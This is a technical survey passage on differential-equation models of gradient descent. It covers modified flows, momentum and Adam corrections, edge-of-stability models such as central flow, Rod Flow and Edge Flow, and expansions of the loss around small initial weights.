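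The principal flow is only approximate on other losses, because it leaves out every term with a third or higher derivative. Simulating it also takes a lot of computation, because it requires all the eigenvalues of the Hessian at every moment. Over many steps, once the weights have become complex, they are not guaranteed to return to real values at the end of each step.

### Tests on neural networks

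Miyagawa derived the correction to every order in η. He calls it a counter term, and he calls gradient flow with the counter term the equation of motion. The same calculation gives a formula for the remaining error, to which each step adds, to leading order, the first term left out of the series. For uncorrected gradient flow that term is ½η²Hg, and its sum over the steps tracked the gap he measured fairly well at η = 0.01.

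Most of the mismatch between the predicted and measured error arose in the first 100 steps. Miyagawa attributes it to large higher derivatives near the random starting point, but the growth of earlier errors, which the formula omits, could also contribute. Adding the first correction reduced the measured gap. He did not try the second correction because its third derivatives would have taken too much memory.

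His most precise test concerns the final layer before a softmax, where adding the same constant to all the weights leaves the loss unchanged, so only weight decay moves the weights in that direction. With step size η = 0.1 and weight decay λ = 0.01, gradient flow gives a decay rate of 0.001 per step, the corrected flow gives 0.0010005, and the measured rate was 0.0010005003. The match is less impressive than it looks, because weight decay makes the loss exactly quadratic in this direction. The exact rate is therefore −ln(1 − ηλ) = −ln(0.999), which can be calculated without any training.

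Layers followed by batch normalization are a better advertisement for the correction. Rescaling the weights of such a layer does not change the network's output, so the gradient is perpendicular to the weight vector. A finite step in a perpendicular direction makes the vector longer, by Pythagoras's theorem, while a continuous flow only rotates it. Let r be the vector's length, δ the strength of weight decay and c the size of the gradient at unit length. Under gradient flow, r decays to zero. Under the corrected flow,

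d(r²)/dt = −(2δ + ηδ²)r² + ηc²/r²,

so if c settles to a constant, r⁴ settles at ηc²/(2δ + ηδ²). This agrees to leading order with earlier results for the discrete algorithm. Here gradient flow gets the long-run behaviour wrong however small η is, and one correction term repairs it.

Rosca and colleagues compared gradient flow, the first-order modified flow and the principal flow. On a small network with random inputs and labels, the principal flow stayed closest to gradient descent over the first few steps, but over more steps it accumulated error when the sharpness was above 2/η. On a small network trained on the Iris dataset, the principal flow again had the smallest error for single steps at the edge of stability. It also reproduced increases in the loss where the loss fell under the other two flows.

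For a larger VGG network on CIFAR-10, they could not simulate the full flow, so they predicted only the gradient's component along the sharpest direction, one step ahead. The principal flow predicted this component much better than the other flows did. But the eigenvectors were held fixed, so its prediction is the old component times 1 − ηλ. The same formula follows from treating the loss as quadratic over one discrete step, so the result supports that local approximation more than it supports complex-valued flows.

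### Momentum and Adam

Most practitioners use optimizers with memory. Heavy-ball momentum, for example, adds a fraction ρ of the previous step to each new one. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Heavy-Ball Momentum Method in Continuous Time and Discretization Error Analysis*, explain that matching a single step in isolation is then unreliable, because the step depends on earlier ones. They use a flow whose coefficients change from step to step and quickly settle, after which its first two terms are

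dθ/dt = −g/(1 − ρ) − η(1 + ρ)/(2(1 − ρ)³) Hg.

The first term alone is gradient flow run faster, so it would lead to the same end point. In the experiments, however, descent with and without momentum ended at different points. The second term is often large. At ρ = 0.9, it is 19 times as large as the correction for plain descent with ten times the step size, which moves at the same speed as descent with momentum.

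The methods of Lyu and colleagues and of Cattaneo and Shigida both extend to any order in η. Cattaneo and Shigida's October 2026 revision proves error bounds for a fixed flow time, with full or random batches. They also prove that, for small enough η, full-batch gradient descent with momentum approaches a certain surface exponentially fast, and that on this surface it is exactly plain gradient descent on a modified loss. *How Memory in Optimization Algorithms Implicitly Modifies the Loss* (Cattaneo and Shigida, 2025) gives a first-order version for optimizers with memory in general.

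For Adam, which rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, the correction usually has the opposite sign. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida (2023), in *On the Implicit Bias of Adam*, derive it for full batches. Adam has two memory settings, β₁ for gradients and β₂ for squared gradients. At the common values 0.9 and 0.999, their formula gives the modified loss

L − 990η‖∇L‖₁

for most of training, where ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes. This term works against the reduction of the gradient. At η = 0.001 its coefficient is −0.99, which makes it doubtful that one correction is enough. The direction of the effect still agreed with their CIFAR-10 experiments, in which settings with a stronger predicted effect generalized worse.

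Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, predict that raising β₂ favours sharper regions when batches are large but flatter ones when they are small. They saw this reversal in a small transformer and in a 280-million-parameter Llama-3 model trained on about 25 billion tokens. Because the derivation makes simplifications, they treat the theory as a guide only to the direction of the effect.

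### When to make the correction

The first correction changes the velocity by a fraction ½η‖Hg‖/‖g‖. Estimating this fraction takes only one extra gradient, evaluated a short distance along g, to approximate Hg. Rosca and colleagues found that ‖Hg‖ correlated strongly with the measured one-step gap throughout training. If the fraction stays at a few percent and only the rough timing of the loss curve matters, gradient flow is good enough. The correction is most valuable for slow effects that gradient flow lacks, such as the shrinking imbalance between layers or the equilibrium length of normalized weights.

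The correction stops helping when ηλ approaches 1 in a direction in which the weights are still moving, which can happen partway through a run. In the two-weight example with η = 0.7, the correction makes the growth rate more accurate on the plateau, where descent multiplies the weights by 1.70 per step, gradient flow by 2.01 and the modified flow by 1.58. But it makes the decay rate less accurate near the minimum, where ηλ = 1.4 and descent multiplies the remaining error by −0.40, gradient flow by 0.25 and the modified flow by 0.09.

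Adding more backward-error correction terms is unlikely to help at the edge of stability. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) adds such a correction to a flow designed for that phase, with no noticeable improvement.

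## Recognizing when the step size is too large for gradient flow

Both plain gradient flow and modified flows in powers of η become inaccurate at the edge of stability. Comparing the sharpness S with 2/η throughout training shows whether a run has reached this point. While S stays below 2/η, gradient flow is usually a good model of gradient descent. Once S reaches 2/η, gradient descent starts to oscillate and leaves the flow's path. Several newer differential equations describe the path it takes after that.

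### The threshold and how to measure it

The threshold comes from the quadratic loss ½λx². Gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηλ at each step, so it diverges once λ exceeds 2/η. With many weights, if the loss is roughly quadratic near the current ones, the same holds for the component of the displacement along each eigenvector of the Hessian, with λ the corresponding eigenvalue. Checking the sharpest direction is enough, because its curvature crosses the threshold first.

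The oscillation grows slowly when the curvature is just above the threshold. With η = 0.01, the threshold is 200, and a curvature of 202 multiplies the component by −1.02 at each step, so the oscillation takes 35 steps to double.

S can be measured using only products of the Hessian H with vectors. Repeatedly multiplying a random unit vector u by H and rescaling the result to length 1 turns u toward the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value, and the length of Hu approaches that absolute value. Automatic differentiation computes Hu with about as much computation as one gradient. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, reuses the vector from the previous step, so one multiplication per step is enough, and reports results similar to those of a dedicated eigenvalue solver. The method fails when a negative eigenvalue is as large in absolute value as the sharpness, as at the saddle in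 the two-weight example, where the eigenvalues are +1 and −1. Adding a constant to every eigenvalue and subtracting it at the end solves this.

In the two-weight example with α = 0.01 and η = 0.1, the sharpness never exceeds 2, well below the threshold of 20, so the run passes the test.

Gradient flow can be a good model even when S is only just below the threshold, where the sharp component changes sign at every step of descent but not under the flow. If the sharpness has risen gradually, both have already reduced that component to almost nothing, and nearly all the remaining movement is in flatter directions, where they agree. The test is less reliable early in a run that starts with a large ηS, before the sharp component has died out.

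### What happens when training reaches 2/η

In many neural networks the sharpness rises during training, a tendency called progressive sharpening that nobody has fully explained. A step size that is safe at the start may therefore become too large later.

One run in the central flow paper by Cohen and colleagues shows the usual sequence. They trained a vision transformer on part of CIFAR-10 with squared loss, full batches and η = 0.01. Gradient descent stayed close to gradient flow for about 2,900 steps, or 29 units of flow time, until the sharpness rose to 2/η = 200. Gradient descent then began to oscillate along the top eigenvector of the Hessian, and the oscillation grew until the loss went up. The sharpness quickly fell below 200, the oscillation died down, and the cycle repeated. Around step 3,600 a second eigenvalue reached 200, and gradient descent began oscillating in two directions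 at once. Meanwhile, the distance between gradient descent and gradient flow kept growing.

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* had described this behaviour in 2021. The sharpness hovered just above the threshold of 2/η, where η is the step size, and the loss rose and fell from step to step while declining over longer stretches. When the experimenters lowered the step size partway through a run, which raises the threshold, the sharpness immediately began to climb again and stopped only at the new threshold. So the sharpness had stopped rising because of the step size, not because it had reached a natural ceiling.

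### How the oscillation lowers the sharpness

A quadratic loss cannot explain this, because its curvature never changes. *Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee) explains it using the cubic term of the loss's Taylor expansion.

Suppose descent is oscillating around a point w̄ along the top eigenvector u, and is currently a distance x from w̄. The gradient it sees is

∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S,

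where ∇S is the gradient of the sharpness with respect to the weights. The term xSu changes sign with x, so it drives the oscillation back and forth but nearly cancels over two steps. The term ½x²∇S comes from the cubic part of the loss and has the same sign on both sides of w̄, so its effect accumulates. At every step it moves the weights by −½ηx²∇S, which is a step of gradient descent on the sharpness itself, with a step size that grows with the square of the oscillation.

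A loss with two weights x and y is enough to show the whole cycle. It comes from *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, by Raphaël Berthier:

L(x, y) = ½(y + x)x² − ε(x + y).

For small ε, this is a valley whose floor is the line x = 0. The curvature across the valley is y, and the ε term tilts the floor so that descent moves toward larger y. The sharpness therefore rises as the loss falls. Leaving out two small terms in the first equation, one step of gradient descent is

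x → (1 − ηy)x, y → y + η(ε − ½x²).

With η = 0.3 and ε = 0.01, the threshold is y = 6.67. While x is close to zero, y rises by 0.003 per step. After y passes 6.67, the oscillation in x grows. When the size of x reaches √(2ε) = 0.14, the bracket in the second equation is zero and y stops rising. Because y is still above the threshold, the oscillation keeps growing, which makes y fall. Once y is below 6.67, the oscillation shrinks, and y starts to rise again when the size of x drops below 0.14.

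The sharpness overshoots because the oscillation needs time to grow. If its size is 0.001 when y crosses the threshold, it takes a little over 100 steps to reach 0.14, and by then y is about 6.96. A smaller oscillation at the crossing means a longer delay and a stronger correction. Berthier ran the example with ε = 0.03 and without the term −εx, which normally keeps x slightly away from zero. The oscillation became exponentially small before the crossing, y rose far past the threshold, and the eventual correction was so strong that gradient descent diverged.

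Real training has other sources of small perturbations. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) traces the perturbation in its runs to rounding error, which keeps the sharp component at around 10⁻⁸ in 32-bit arithmetic.

### Central flow

Tracking each oscillation is difficult, and the motion is often chaotic when several directions are unstable. Cohen and colleagues model only the average path.

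Averaging the gradient formula above over an oscillation removes the term in x and leaves the one in x². The averaged weights therefore follow

dw̄/dt = −∇L(w̄) − ½σ²∇S(w̄),

where σ² is the average of x². To find σ², they use the observation that S stops rising at 2/η. Along this flow, the sharpness changes at the rate

dS/dt = −∇S·∇L − ½σ²‖∇S‖².

Setting this to zero gives

σ² = −2∇S·∇L/‖∇S‖².

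With this value, the second term of the flow exactly cancels the part of −∇L that would raise the sharpness. Central flow is therefore gradient flow confined to the region where S ≤ 2/η, and σ² acts as a Lagrange multiplier, the strength of the force that enforces this limit. When the sharpness is below 2/η, σ² is zero and the equation is plain gradient flow. The same is true when the sharpness is at 2/η and gradient flow would lower it, and the sharpness then falls below 2/η.

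When several Hessian eigenvalues are at 2/η, a covariance matrix Σ replaces σ². Σ must keep every Hessian eigenvalue from rising above 2/η, act only in directions where the eigenvalue is at 2/η, and have no negative eigenvalues of its own. These conditions determine Σ uniquely, but finding it requires solving a small optimization problem, called a semidefinite complementarity problem, at each moment.

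The two-weight example allows an exact check. With η = 1.1, the threshold 2/η is about 1.82, below the sharpness of 2 at the minimum, so gradient descent cannot settle there. Started from a = b = 0.01, it eventually alternates between a = b = 1.116 and a = b = 0.815. If w is the common value of the two weights, central flow stops where 3w² − 1 = 2/η.

| | Gradient descent | Central flow | Gradient flow |
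| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of each weight | 0.965 | 0.969 | 1 |
| Size of the oscillation in each weight | 0.151 | 0.142 | 0 |
| Average loss | 0.043 | 0.039 | 0 |

The loss at the central flow's end point is only 0.002. The oscillation contributes the rest of the predicted 0.039, and in general its contribution is the sum of the eigenvalues of Σ, divided by η. The oscillation adds to the loss because gradient descent bounces between the walls of a valley, where the loss is higher than on the floor. The loss along the central flow never increases, so the ups and downs in a training curve at the edge of stability come from the oscillation. The constraint on sharpness slows training, because part of the gradient goes into holding the sharpness down.

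In the vision transformer run, central flow stayed close to gradient descent in weight space. While three directions were unstable, it also predicted the variance of the oscillation along each one. Cohen and colleagues found similar agreement across several other architectures. The central flow equation is derived informally, but these results are strong evidence for it, particularly since σ² is not fitted to the observed oscillations.

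Central flow becomes less accurate as η increases. In some runs, terms beyond the cubic make it slightly mispredict Σ, and the error builds up. Large spikes in the loss can also make it inaccurate. Both problems were more common with cross-entropy than with squared loss. Central flow is also temporarily wrong just after the sharpness first reaches 2/η, because it starts holding the sharpness down immediately, while gradient descent does so only after the oscillation has grown. During this period, plain gradient flow is closer to gradient descent.

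### Three timescales

The averaging is the informal step in this derivation. It assumes that the oscillation is fast compared with everything else, without specifying a limit in which this becomes true. The usual limit η → 0 does not work, because the threshold is never reached in that limit.

Berthier keeps η fixed and makes the valley steep compared with the slope along its floor. He writes the loss as g + εh and lets ε go to zero, where g forms the valley and h drives the motion along it. In the example above, g is ½(y + x)x² and h is −(x + y). Gradient descent then has three timescales, measured in steps k.

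The sign of x flips on the timescale k. To find the next timescale, we write the size of the oscillation as √ε·p and the excess sharpness y − 2/η as √ε·q, and substitute these into the update. To leading order, each step changes p by √ε·ηpq and q by √ε·η(1 − ½p²), so the cycle of growth and correction runs on the timescale ε^(1/2)k. Motion along the valley floor has a speed proportional to ε, so its timescale is εk. The numbers for η = 0.3 are as follows.

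| ε | Steps for y to rise by 1 below the threshold | Steps in one small self-stabilization cycle | Typical size of x at the edge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 333 | 148 | 0.14 |
| 0.0001 | 33,333 | 1,481 | 0.014 |

As ε shrinks, the slow motion separates from the cycles and the fluctuations get smaller. In the limit, y rises steadily to 6.67 and stays there, as central flow predicts.

For general valleys, Berthier uses the method of multiple scales, which treats the three times as independent variables, expands the weights in powers of √ε and matches terms of the same order. The equations come from setting to zero whatever would make a term in the expansion grow without limit. Order ε^(1/2) gives the sign flips, and order ε gives both the self-stabilization cycle and the motion along the floor. The leading term is central flow, with σ² equal to the average squared oscillation over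 a cycle.

This derivation is formal. It does not prove that the expansion converges or bound the remainder, and Berthier describes the results as conjectures with strong supporting evidence. It also assumes that the limiting path stays where the sharpness is at most 2/η, so it explains which path descent takes if that bound holds, but not why the bound holds. The bound can fail, as the run without the −εx term shows, and Berthier conjectures that some perturbation across the valley is always necessary.

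Going one order further in the minimal example shows how the fluctuations change over time. They die down when the cubic term is ½x³, but if its coefficient is below about 0.24, they grow until the expansion no longer applies. In neural networks, the fluctuations also seem to die down as long as only one eigenvalue is at the threshold. When a second one reaches it, they increase and persist, because descent oscillates along a single line at any moment. Oscillating along one line can't in general keep both eigenvalues from exceeding the threshold, so the line has to keep turning. Berthier shows this in a network with two hidden layers trained at η = 0.03.

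### Rod Flow and Edge Flow

Central flow averages over both the sign flips and the self-stabilization cycles, so it cannot reproduce the overshoot in sharpness or the individual spikes in the loss. Two other models average only over the sign flips.

*Rod Flow* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) treats two consecutive iterates as the ends of a rod. The midpoint w̄ follows the negative average of the gradients at the two ends. A matrix represents the rod's direction and length. The gradients at the ends make it grow, and a damping term makes it shrink. Unlike central flow, Rod Flow uses the loss at the points gradient descent visits, without a Taylor expansion around the midpoint.

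They tested it on a two-variable loss and three small networks. It followed gradient descent more closely than central flow did on the two-variable loss and the convolutional network, but somewhat less closely on the multilayer perceptron and the transformer. In the network tests, however, they started the flows only after gradient descent had settled into steady oscillation, so these tests skip the most turbulent part of training.

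Marion tried Rod Flow from the beginning of training, on a small perceptron with η = 0.017. Rod Flow did not reproduce the edge of stability, and its sharpness rose past the threshold 2/η as it does under gradient flow. Before the oscillation starts, the gradients at both ends of the rod are nearly equal and point downhill. This keeps the rod's length roughly constant, so it does not start to grow exponentially when the sharpness crosses 2/η.

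Edge Flow, Marion's own model, has separate equations for the midpoint w̄, a unit vector u and an oscillation size x:

dw̄/dt = −½[∇L(w̄ + xu) + ∇L(w̄ − xu)],

du/dt = 2(Hu − (uᵀHu)u),

dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x.

The second equation turns u toward the sharpest direction, and the third makes the oscillation grow exactly when S is above the threshold. The feedback between x and w̄ limits the sharpness, without the model imposing a limit explicitly. In a numerical simulation, x would decay to almost zero before S reaches the threshold, so Marion gives it a minimum value.

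Marion tested Edge Flow on a convolutional network, a residual network and a vision transformer, each with squared loss and with cross-entropy, using 1,000 images from four CIFAR-10 classes. Edge Flow followed gradient descent in all six cases, including the overshoot in sharpness and the damped cycles after it. It is weakest at predicting when those cycles occur, because their timing depends on the minimum value of x and on how finely one integrates the equations. When several eigenvalues were at the threshold, the sharpness under gradient descent settled somewhat above 2/η, and Edge Flow reproduced only part of this excess. In the one case where Marion also ran central flow, the two flows were closer to each other than either was to gradient descent, so Edge Flow's extra detail made little difference to the overall path.

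Marion concludes from his experiments that loss spikes come from taking a sharp turn in too few steps. When he split each step of the midpoint's equation into eight smaller ones, keeping the threshold at 2/η, the spike at the onset disappeared but the self-stabilization remained. With a step size of 0.4, gradient descent diverged while Edge Flow with four substeps trained stably. The experiments used a small perceptron and 400 images, so we don't yet know whether this holds for large models.

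In their November paper, Regis and Chewi repair Rod Flow and connect it to central flow. Both follow from a function of two points that Litman had introduced earlier in 2026, called the edge coupling:

L(w) + L(w′) − ‖w − w′‖²/(2η).

Its gradient is zero exactly when a gradient descent step takes w to w′ and another takes w′ back to w. This covers both resting points, where w = w′, and two-step oscillations. Let δ be half the difference between the two points. Moving the midpoint downhill on this function and δ uphill gives a new Rod Flow, in which

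dδ/dt = ½[∇L(w̄ + δ) − ∇L(w̄ − δ)] − (2/η)δ.

The downhill part of the gradient, which kept the original rod from reacting, cancels in the difference. For small δ the right-hand side is (H − (2/η)I)δ, so the rod grows in any direction where the curvature exceeds 2/η. The new version follows gradient descent through the onset if δ is given a minimum length to stand in for rounding error. In the two-weight example with η = 1.1, it has a resting point that exactly matches gradient descent's oscillation between 1.116 and 0.815. Edge Flow and central flow both rest at a slightly different point.

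Central flow comes from the same function if we replace the loss with its quadratic approximation around the midpoint and treat the oscillation as a multiplier instead of a moving quantity. This suggests that central flow is Rod Flow averaged over the self-stabilization cycles. Regis and Chewi tested this on a perceptron with two eigenvalues at the threshold. They averaged the matrix formed from δ over increasingly long windows and compared it with central flow's Σ. The normalized distance fell from 0.69 for a single step to 0.06 for a window of 250 steps.

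| Model | How it represents the oscillation | What it averages away | Behaviour at the onset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Central flow | Covariance matrix set by the limit on sharpness | Sign flips and self-stabilization cycles | Holds S at 2/η, with no overshoot |
| Original Rod Flow | Matrix with its own equation | Sign flips | Misses the onset |
| Revised Rod Flow | One vector, δ | Sign flips | Follows the onset, given a minimum length |
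| Edge Flow | Direction u and size x | Sign flips | Reproduces the overshoot, with errors in timing |

Berthier judges that the more detailed models are only slightly more accurate than central flow, because the cycles they generate often have the wrong size or timing. His comparison came before the revised Rod Flow.

### Choosing a model for a given run

Simulating any of these models takes more computation than running gradient descent. Edge Flow needs at least two gradients and one Hessian product for every step of gradient descent, and central flow also needs the top eigenvectors. The models are useful for working out why a run took the path it did, or how the path would change with η, but running gradient descent is a more efficient way to find out where a particular run ends up.

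For analysis, the choice of flow depends mainly on ηS. If ηS stays below 2, plain gradient flow is suitable. If it rises gradually to 2 and stays there, central flow is suitable for the overall path and the trend in the loss. Edge Flow or the revised Rod Flow is better for questions about the onset itself, such as how far the sharpness overshoots or why the loss spikes.

Other optimizers have different thresholds for S. For heavy-ball momentum with momentum fraction ρ, Regis and Chewi's analysis gives 2(1 + ρ)/η, or 3.8/η at ρ = 0.9. For Adam with β₁ = 0.9, the threshold is 38/η, and it applies to the Hessian after Adam's rescaling of the weights. The November paper derives central flows and Rod Flows for both optimizers.

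Some runs need direct simulation of gradient descent. Cohen and colleagues only claim that central flow is accurate when training starts below the sharpness threshold. In the two-weight example with η = 0.1, the threshold is 20, but the sharpness at a = b = 10 is 299. From there, gradient flow goes smoothly to a = b = 1, while the first step of gradient descent takes both weights to −89 and the second takes them past 70,000. The averaged flows are also unreliable when the gradient jumps by orders of magnitude within a few steps, which Regis and Chewi say no differential equation can capture. All of the averaged flows assume full batches, and Cohen and colleagues leave a central flow for random batches as an open question.

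## Expanding the loss around small weights

Even where gradient flow describes a training run well, we can solve it exactly for only a few losses, such as the one with two weights. If the initial weights are small, we can approximate the loss by the first terms of its expansion in the weights, which are much larger than the rest near zero. Gradient flow on those terms alone is often simple enough to solve.

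### The procedure

Write the weights as θ = αφ, where the entries of φ are of order one. Then expand in two stages, starting with the loss as a function of the network's output f. For squared loss with target y,

½E[(y − f)²] = ½E[y²] − E[yf] + ½E[f²],

where E is the average over the training examples. The first term is the loss at zero output, and E[yf] is the correlation between output and target. Bantzis, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, use the same expansion for a general loss C:

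C(f) = C(0) + ∇C(0)·f + terms quadratic in f.

Here minus the gradient of the loss at zero output takes the place of the target.

The second stage is to expand f in the weights. A term of degree m in the weights has a factor of αᵐ, so lower-degree terms are larger when α is small. The leading term is the nonconstant, nonzero term of lowest degree, and its degree is the order κ. The leading-order flow is gradient flow on this term alone.

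For the two-weight loss, f = ab and y = 1, so

L = ½ − ab + ½a²b².

The leading term is −ab, κ is 2, and the approximation omits only half the squared output. Most networks also have higher-degree terms in f itself. Writing down the lowest-degree term of each kind is useful because the one with the lower degree usually makes the approximation inaccurate first.

Dropping the squared output from the loss gives the biggest simplification. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer networks, whose output is a sum over hidden units. The correlation E[yf] is therefore also a sum over units, so at leading order each unit moves as if the others were absent. The paper calls a unit's share of this sum its utility and defines κ as the degree of the utility's lowest-order term. The approximation holds until some unit's weights reach order one.

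The order κ also determines how α affects the speed of training. If ℓ is the leading term, substituting θ = αφ into gradient flow gives

dφ/dt = −α^(κ−2)∇ℓ(φ).

For κ = 2, the factor is 1, so the weights' relative growth rate does not depend on α. For larger κ, weights that start smaller also grow more slowly relative to their size.

Wider networks need a smaller α, because the output has to be small, not just each weight. In a two-layer network with m hidden units, each unit contributes about α² to the output, and the total can reach mα² when the contributions add up instead of cancelling. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025) gives a matching result for two-layer ReLU networks as m goes to infinity. If both layers start at scale α, the hidden weights move far relative to their starting size when α² shrinks faster than 1/m, and hardly move, as in the lazy regime,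 when it shrinks more slowly. At a width of 10,000, α = 0.01 is borderline because mα² = 1.

Expanding the loss around small weights differs from linearizing the network at its starting point. *Taylorized Training* (2020) expands the output in powers of the displacement from the initial weights, and for a four-layer convolutional network the approximation improved with every order from one to four. The first order, which is the lazy-regime linearization, is inaccurate when the weights start small. Starting from a = b = α = 0.01, it gives weights of about α(1 + t), or 0.04 at t = 3, while the exact value is 0.197.

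### The two-weight example to second order

With a = b = w, the flow is dw/dt = w − w³. To go beyond the leading term, put w = αw₁ + α³w₃ + … into this equation and match powers of α. Order α gives w₁ = eᵗ, as before. Order α³ gives dw₃/dt = w₃ − w₁³ with w₃ = 0 at the start, and its solution is −½(e^(3t) − eᵗ). Hence

w = αeᵗ − ½α³(e^(3t) − eᵗ) + …,

and substituting this into the loss gives

L = ½ − α²e^(2t) + α⁴(3/2·e^(4t) − e^(2t)) + ….

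The table compares these formulas with the exact solution for α = 0.01.

| Flow time t | w, exact | w, one term | w, two terms | Loss, exact | Loss, to order α² | Loss, to order α⁴ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.197 | 0.201 | 0.197 | 0.462 | 0.460 | 0.462 |
| 3.8 | 0.408 | 0.447 | 0.402 | 0.347 | 0.300 | 0.360 |
| 4.6 | 0.705 | 0.995 | 0.503 | 0.126 | −0.490 | 0.979 |
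| 5 | 0.829 | 1.484 | −0.150 | 0.049 | −1.703 | 5.575 |

The leading term is a good approximation up to t = 3, and adding the second term makes it nearly perfect. The correction to w reaches 10% of the leading term near t = 3.8. The relative correction to the drop in the loss is about three times as large, so it reaches 10% earlier, near t = 3.25. By t = 4.6 the order-α² formula gives a negative loss, which is impossible for a sum of squares.

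More terms do not help after that. The exact solution can be rewritten as

w = αeᵗ / √(1 + α²(e^(2t) − 1)),

and its power series in α converges only while α²(e^(2t) − 1) is below 1, which means until t ≈ ln(1/α), or 4.6 here. At t = 5, a third term moves the estimate of w from −0.15 to 2.55.

A smaller α postpones the failure but does not prevent it. The size of each correction depends on αeᵗ, which eventually reaches 1 for any positive α. With α = 0.0001, the correction to w reaches 10% at t ≈ 8.4 instead of 3.8, but w is still about 0.41 and the loss about 0.35 when this happens. So at any fixed time, the expansion becomes exact as α goes to zero, but it never covers the whole first drop in the loss.

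We can avoid this failure by expanding the loss but not the path. If we keep the squared output in the loss and solve the resulting flow exactly, growth stops where it should. In the two-weight example, the truncated loss is the full loss, so the answer is exact. In other models, this flow is harder to solve than the leading-order flow, though we can sometimes still solve it.

### What sets the order

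The table lists the leading term for several small models. Except in the first and last rows, each model has one input x with E[x²] = 1, and the correlation in the leading term equals 1. SiLU is the activation z·sigmoid(z), which is ½z + ¼z² + … near zero.

| Model | Leading term | κ | Lowest-degree terms dropped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three linear layers, output abc, target 1 | −abc | 3 | ½a²b²c² (degree 6) |
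| a·tanh(bx) | −ab | 2 | ⅓ab³E[yx³] and ½a²b² (degree 4) |
| a·SiLU(bx) | −½ab | 2 | −¼ab²E[yx²] (degree 3) |
| a·bx·tanh(bx) | −ab² | 3 | ⅓ab⁴E[yx⁴] (degree 5) |
| Output ab with logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−ab)) | −½ab | 2 | ⅛a²b² (degree 4) |

In a linear network, κ equals the depth if every layer starts small. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, start the first r layers at a small scale and the others at order one. They find that r, rather than the total depth, determines how the length of the plateau depends on that scale. In the product abc, for instance, if c starts at 1 and a and b both start at α, the leading term has degree two in the small weights, and early on a and b grow as they do in the two-weight example.

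The activation function affects the expansion through its first non-zero derivative at zero. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding the Condensation of Neural Networks at Initial Training*, call the order of this derivative the multiplicity p. If the activation is zero at zero and the target correlates with the first term of the output, a two-layer network has κ = p + 1. With two hidden layers the degrees compound, and κ is 1 + p + p², which is 7 for p = 2. Zhou and colleagues trained two-layer networks on 40 points from a wavy curve. Early in training, the output lay on a straight line for tanh, a parabola for x·tanh(x) and a cubic for x²·tanh(x), as the expansion predicts. They used the Adam optimizer, so the experiment tests the expansion of the output more than it tests gradient flow.

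The tanh network shows why one should list the dropped terms. With x = y = 1, its loss is

½ − ab + ⅓ab³ + ½a²b² + terms of degree 6.

The cubic term of tanh enters at the same order as the squared output, so a second-order calculation that treats the network as linear is wrong. Starting from a = b = α, the average of the two weights falls below αeᵗ by (5/6)α³(e^(3t) − eᵗ). For the linear network, the coefficient is 1/2 instead of 5/6. When α = 0.01, the correction for the tanh network reaches 10% of αeᵗ near t = 3.5.

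The two weights also stop being exactly equal, because tanh breaks the conservation law for a² − b². Rawal and DeWeese prove that the difference between the squared sizes of neighbouring layers changes at a rate governed by zσ′(z) − σ(z), where σ is the activation and z its input. This quantity is zero for a linear activation and about −⅔z³ for tanh. In the example, a² − b² grows as ⅓α⁴(e^(4t) − 1), which is only about 0.004 at t = 3.5. Because zσ′(z) − σ(z) is small when z is near zero, Rawal and DeWeese can follow the full gradient flow of a deep network through its first escape from the saddle, for smooth activations including tanh, GELU and SiLU.

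The theory assumes that the target has some linear correlation with the input, so E[yx] is not zero. For a network with such activations and no biases, the leading term depends on the data only through E[yx]. Several features in the target therefore add up to one direction, and they start to grow together instead of one after another.

When E[yx] is zero, the leading term comes from a higher power of the input, if there is one. Suppose x has a standard normal distribution and y = x² − 1. A SiLU unit has the leading term −½ab², so κ rises to 3. A tanh unit without a bias computes an odd function, which is uncorrelated with this target, so the loss cannot fall below its value at zero weights and the weights do not escape.

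The target y = x³ − 3x also has no linear correlation with x, and its correlation with the cubic term of a tanh unit gives 2ab³, which has degree four. The squared output starts at ½a²b², also of degree four, so the leading term is 2ab³ + ½a²b². A calculation that keeps only the correlation gets even the earliest motion wrong. With more than one hidden unit, the squared output also couples the units from the beginning. The degree of the squared output is twice that of the lowest term in f, whether or not that term correlates with the target, so one should compare this degree with κ before dropping the squared output.

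Changing the loss function has less effect. With K classes and zero output, softmax gives each class a probability of 1/K. The negative gradient of the cross-entropy is then the usual label vector (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others) with 1/K subtracted from every entry. So to leading order, cross-entropy training is the same as squared-loss training on these shifted labels, and the two first differ at the next order. With the logistic loss in the table, the weights at first grow as αe^(t/2), half the rate for squared loss, and later grow without limit because the loss has no minimum at finite weights.

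The loss of a ReLU network can still be expanded in the network's output, but the leading term is not a polynomial in the weights. It still has a definite degree if the network has no biases.

### Networks that do not start at a saddle

The expansion assumes that the gradient vanishes at zero weights, but adding a bias c to the output breaks this assumption. The expansion then contains the term −cE[y], which has degree one, so κ is 1 and the loss begins to fall at once. To leading order in the other weights, c follows dc/dt = E[y] − c, so c covers 95% of the distance to the average target E[y] by t = 3, whatever α is.

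The remedy is to expand around the critical point where c equals E[y] and the other weights are zero. The target in every formula then becomes y − E[y]. Subtracting the average from the targets before training has the same effect. The two phases overlap for α = 0.01, since the plateau in the two-weight example lasts only about 4.6 units of time, but they separate as α shrinks.

van Rossem and Saxe (2024), in *When Representations Align*, find the same division without assuming any particular architecture. They model how a large network learns two training examples, by treating the network as a smooth function that is nearly linear between them. In their formula for the loss, one part decays exponentially as the network fits the average output, and the other has a plateau if the initial weights are small. After they fitted three learning rates, the formula matched a 20-layer network with leaky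 ReLU activations, except when the initial weights were very large.

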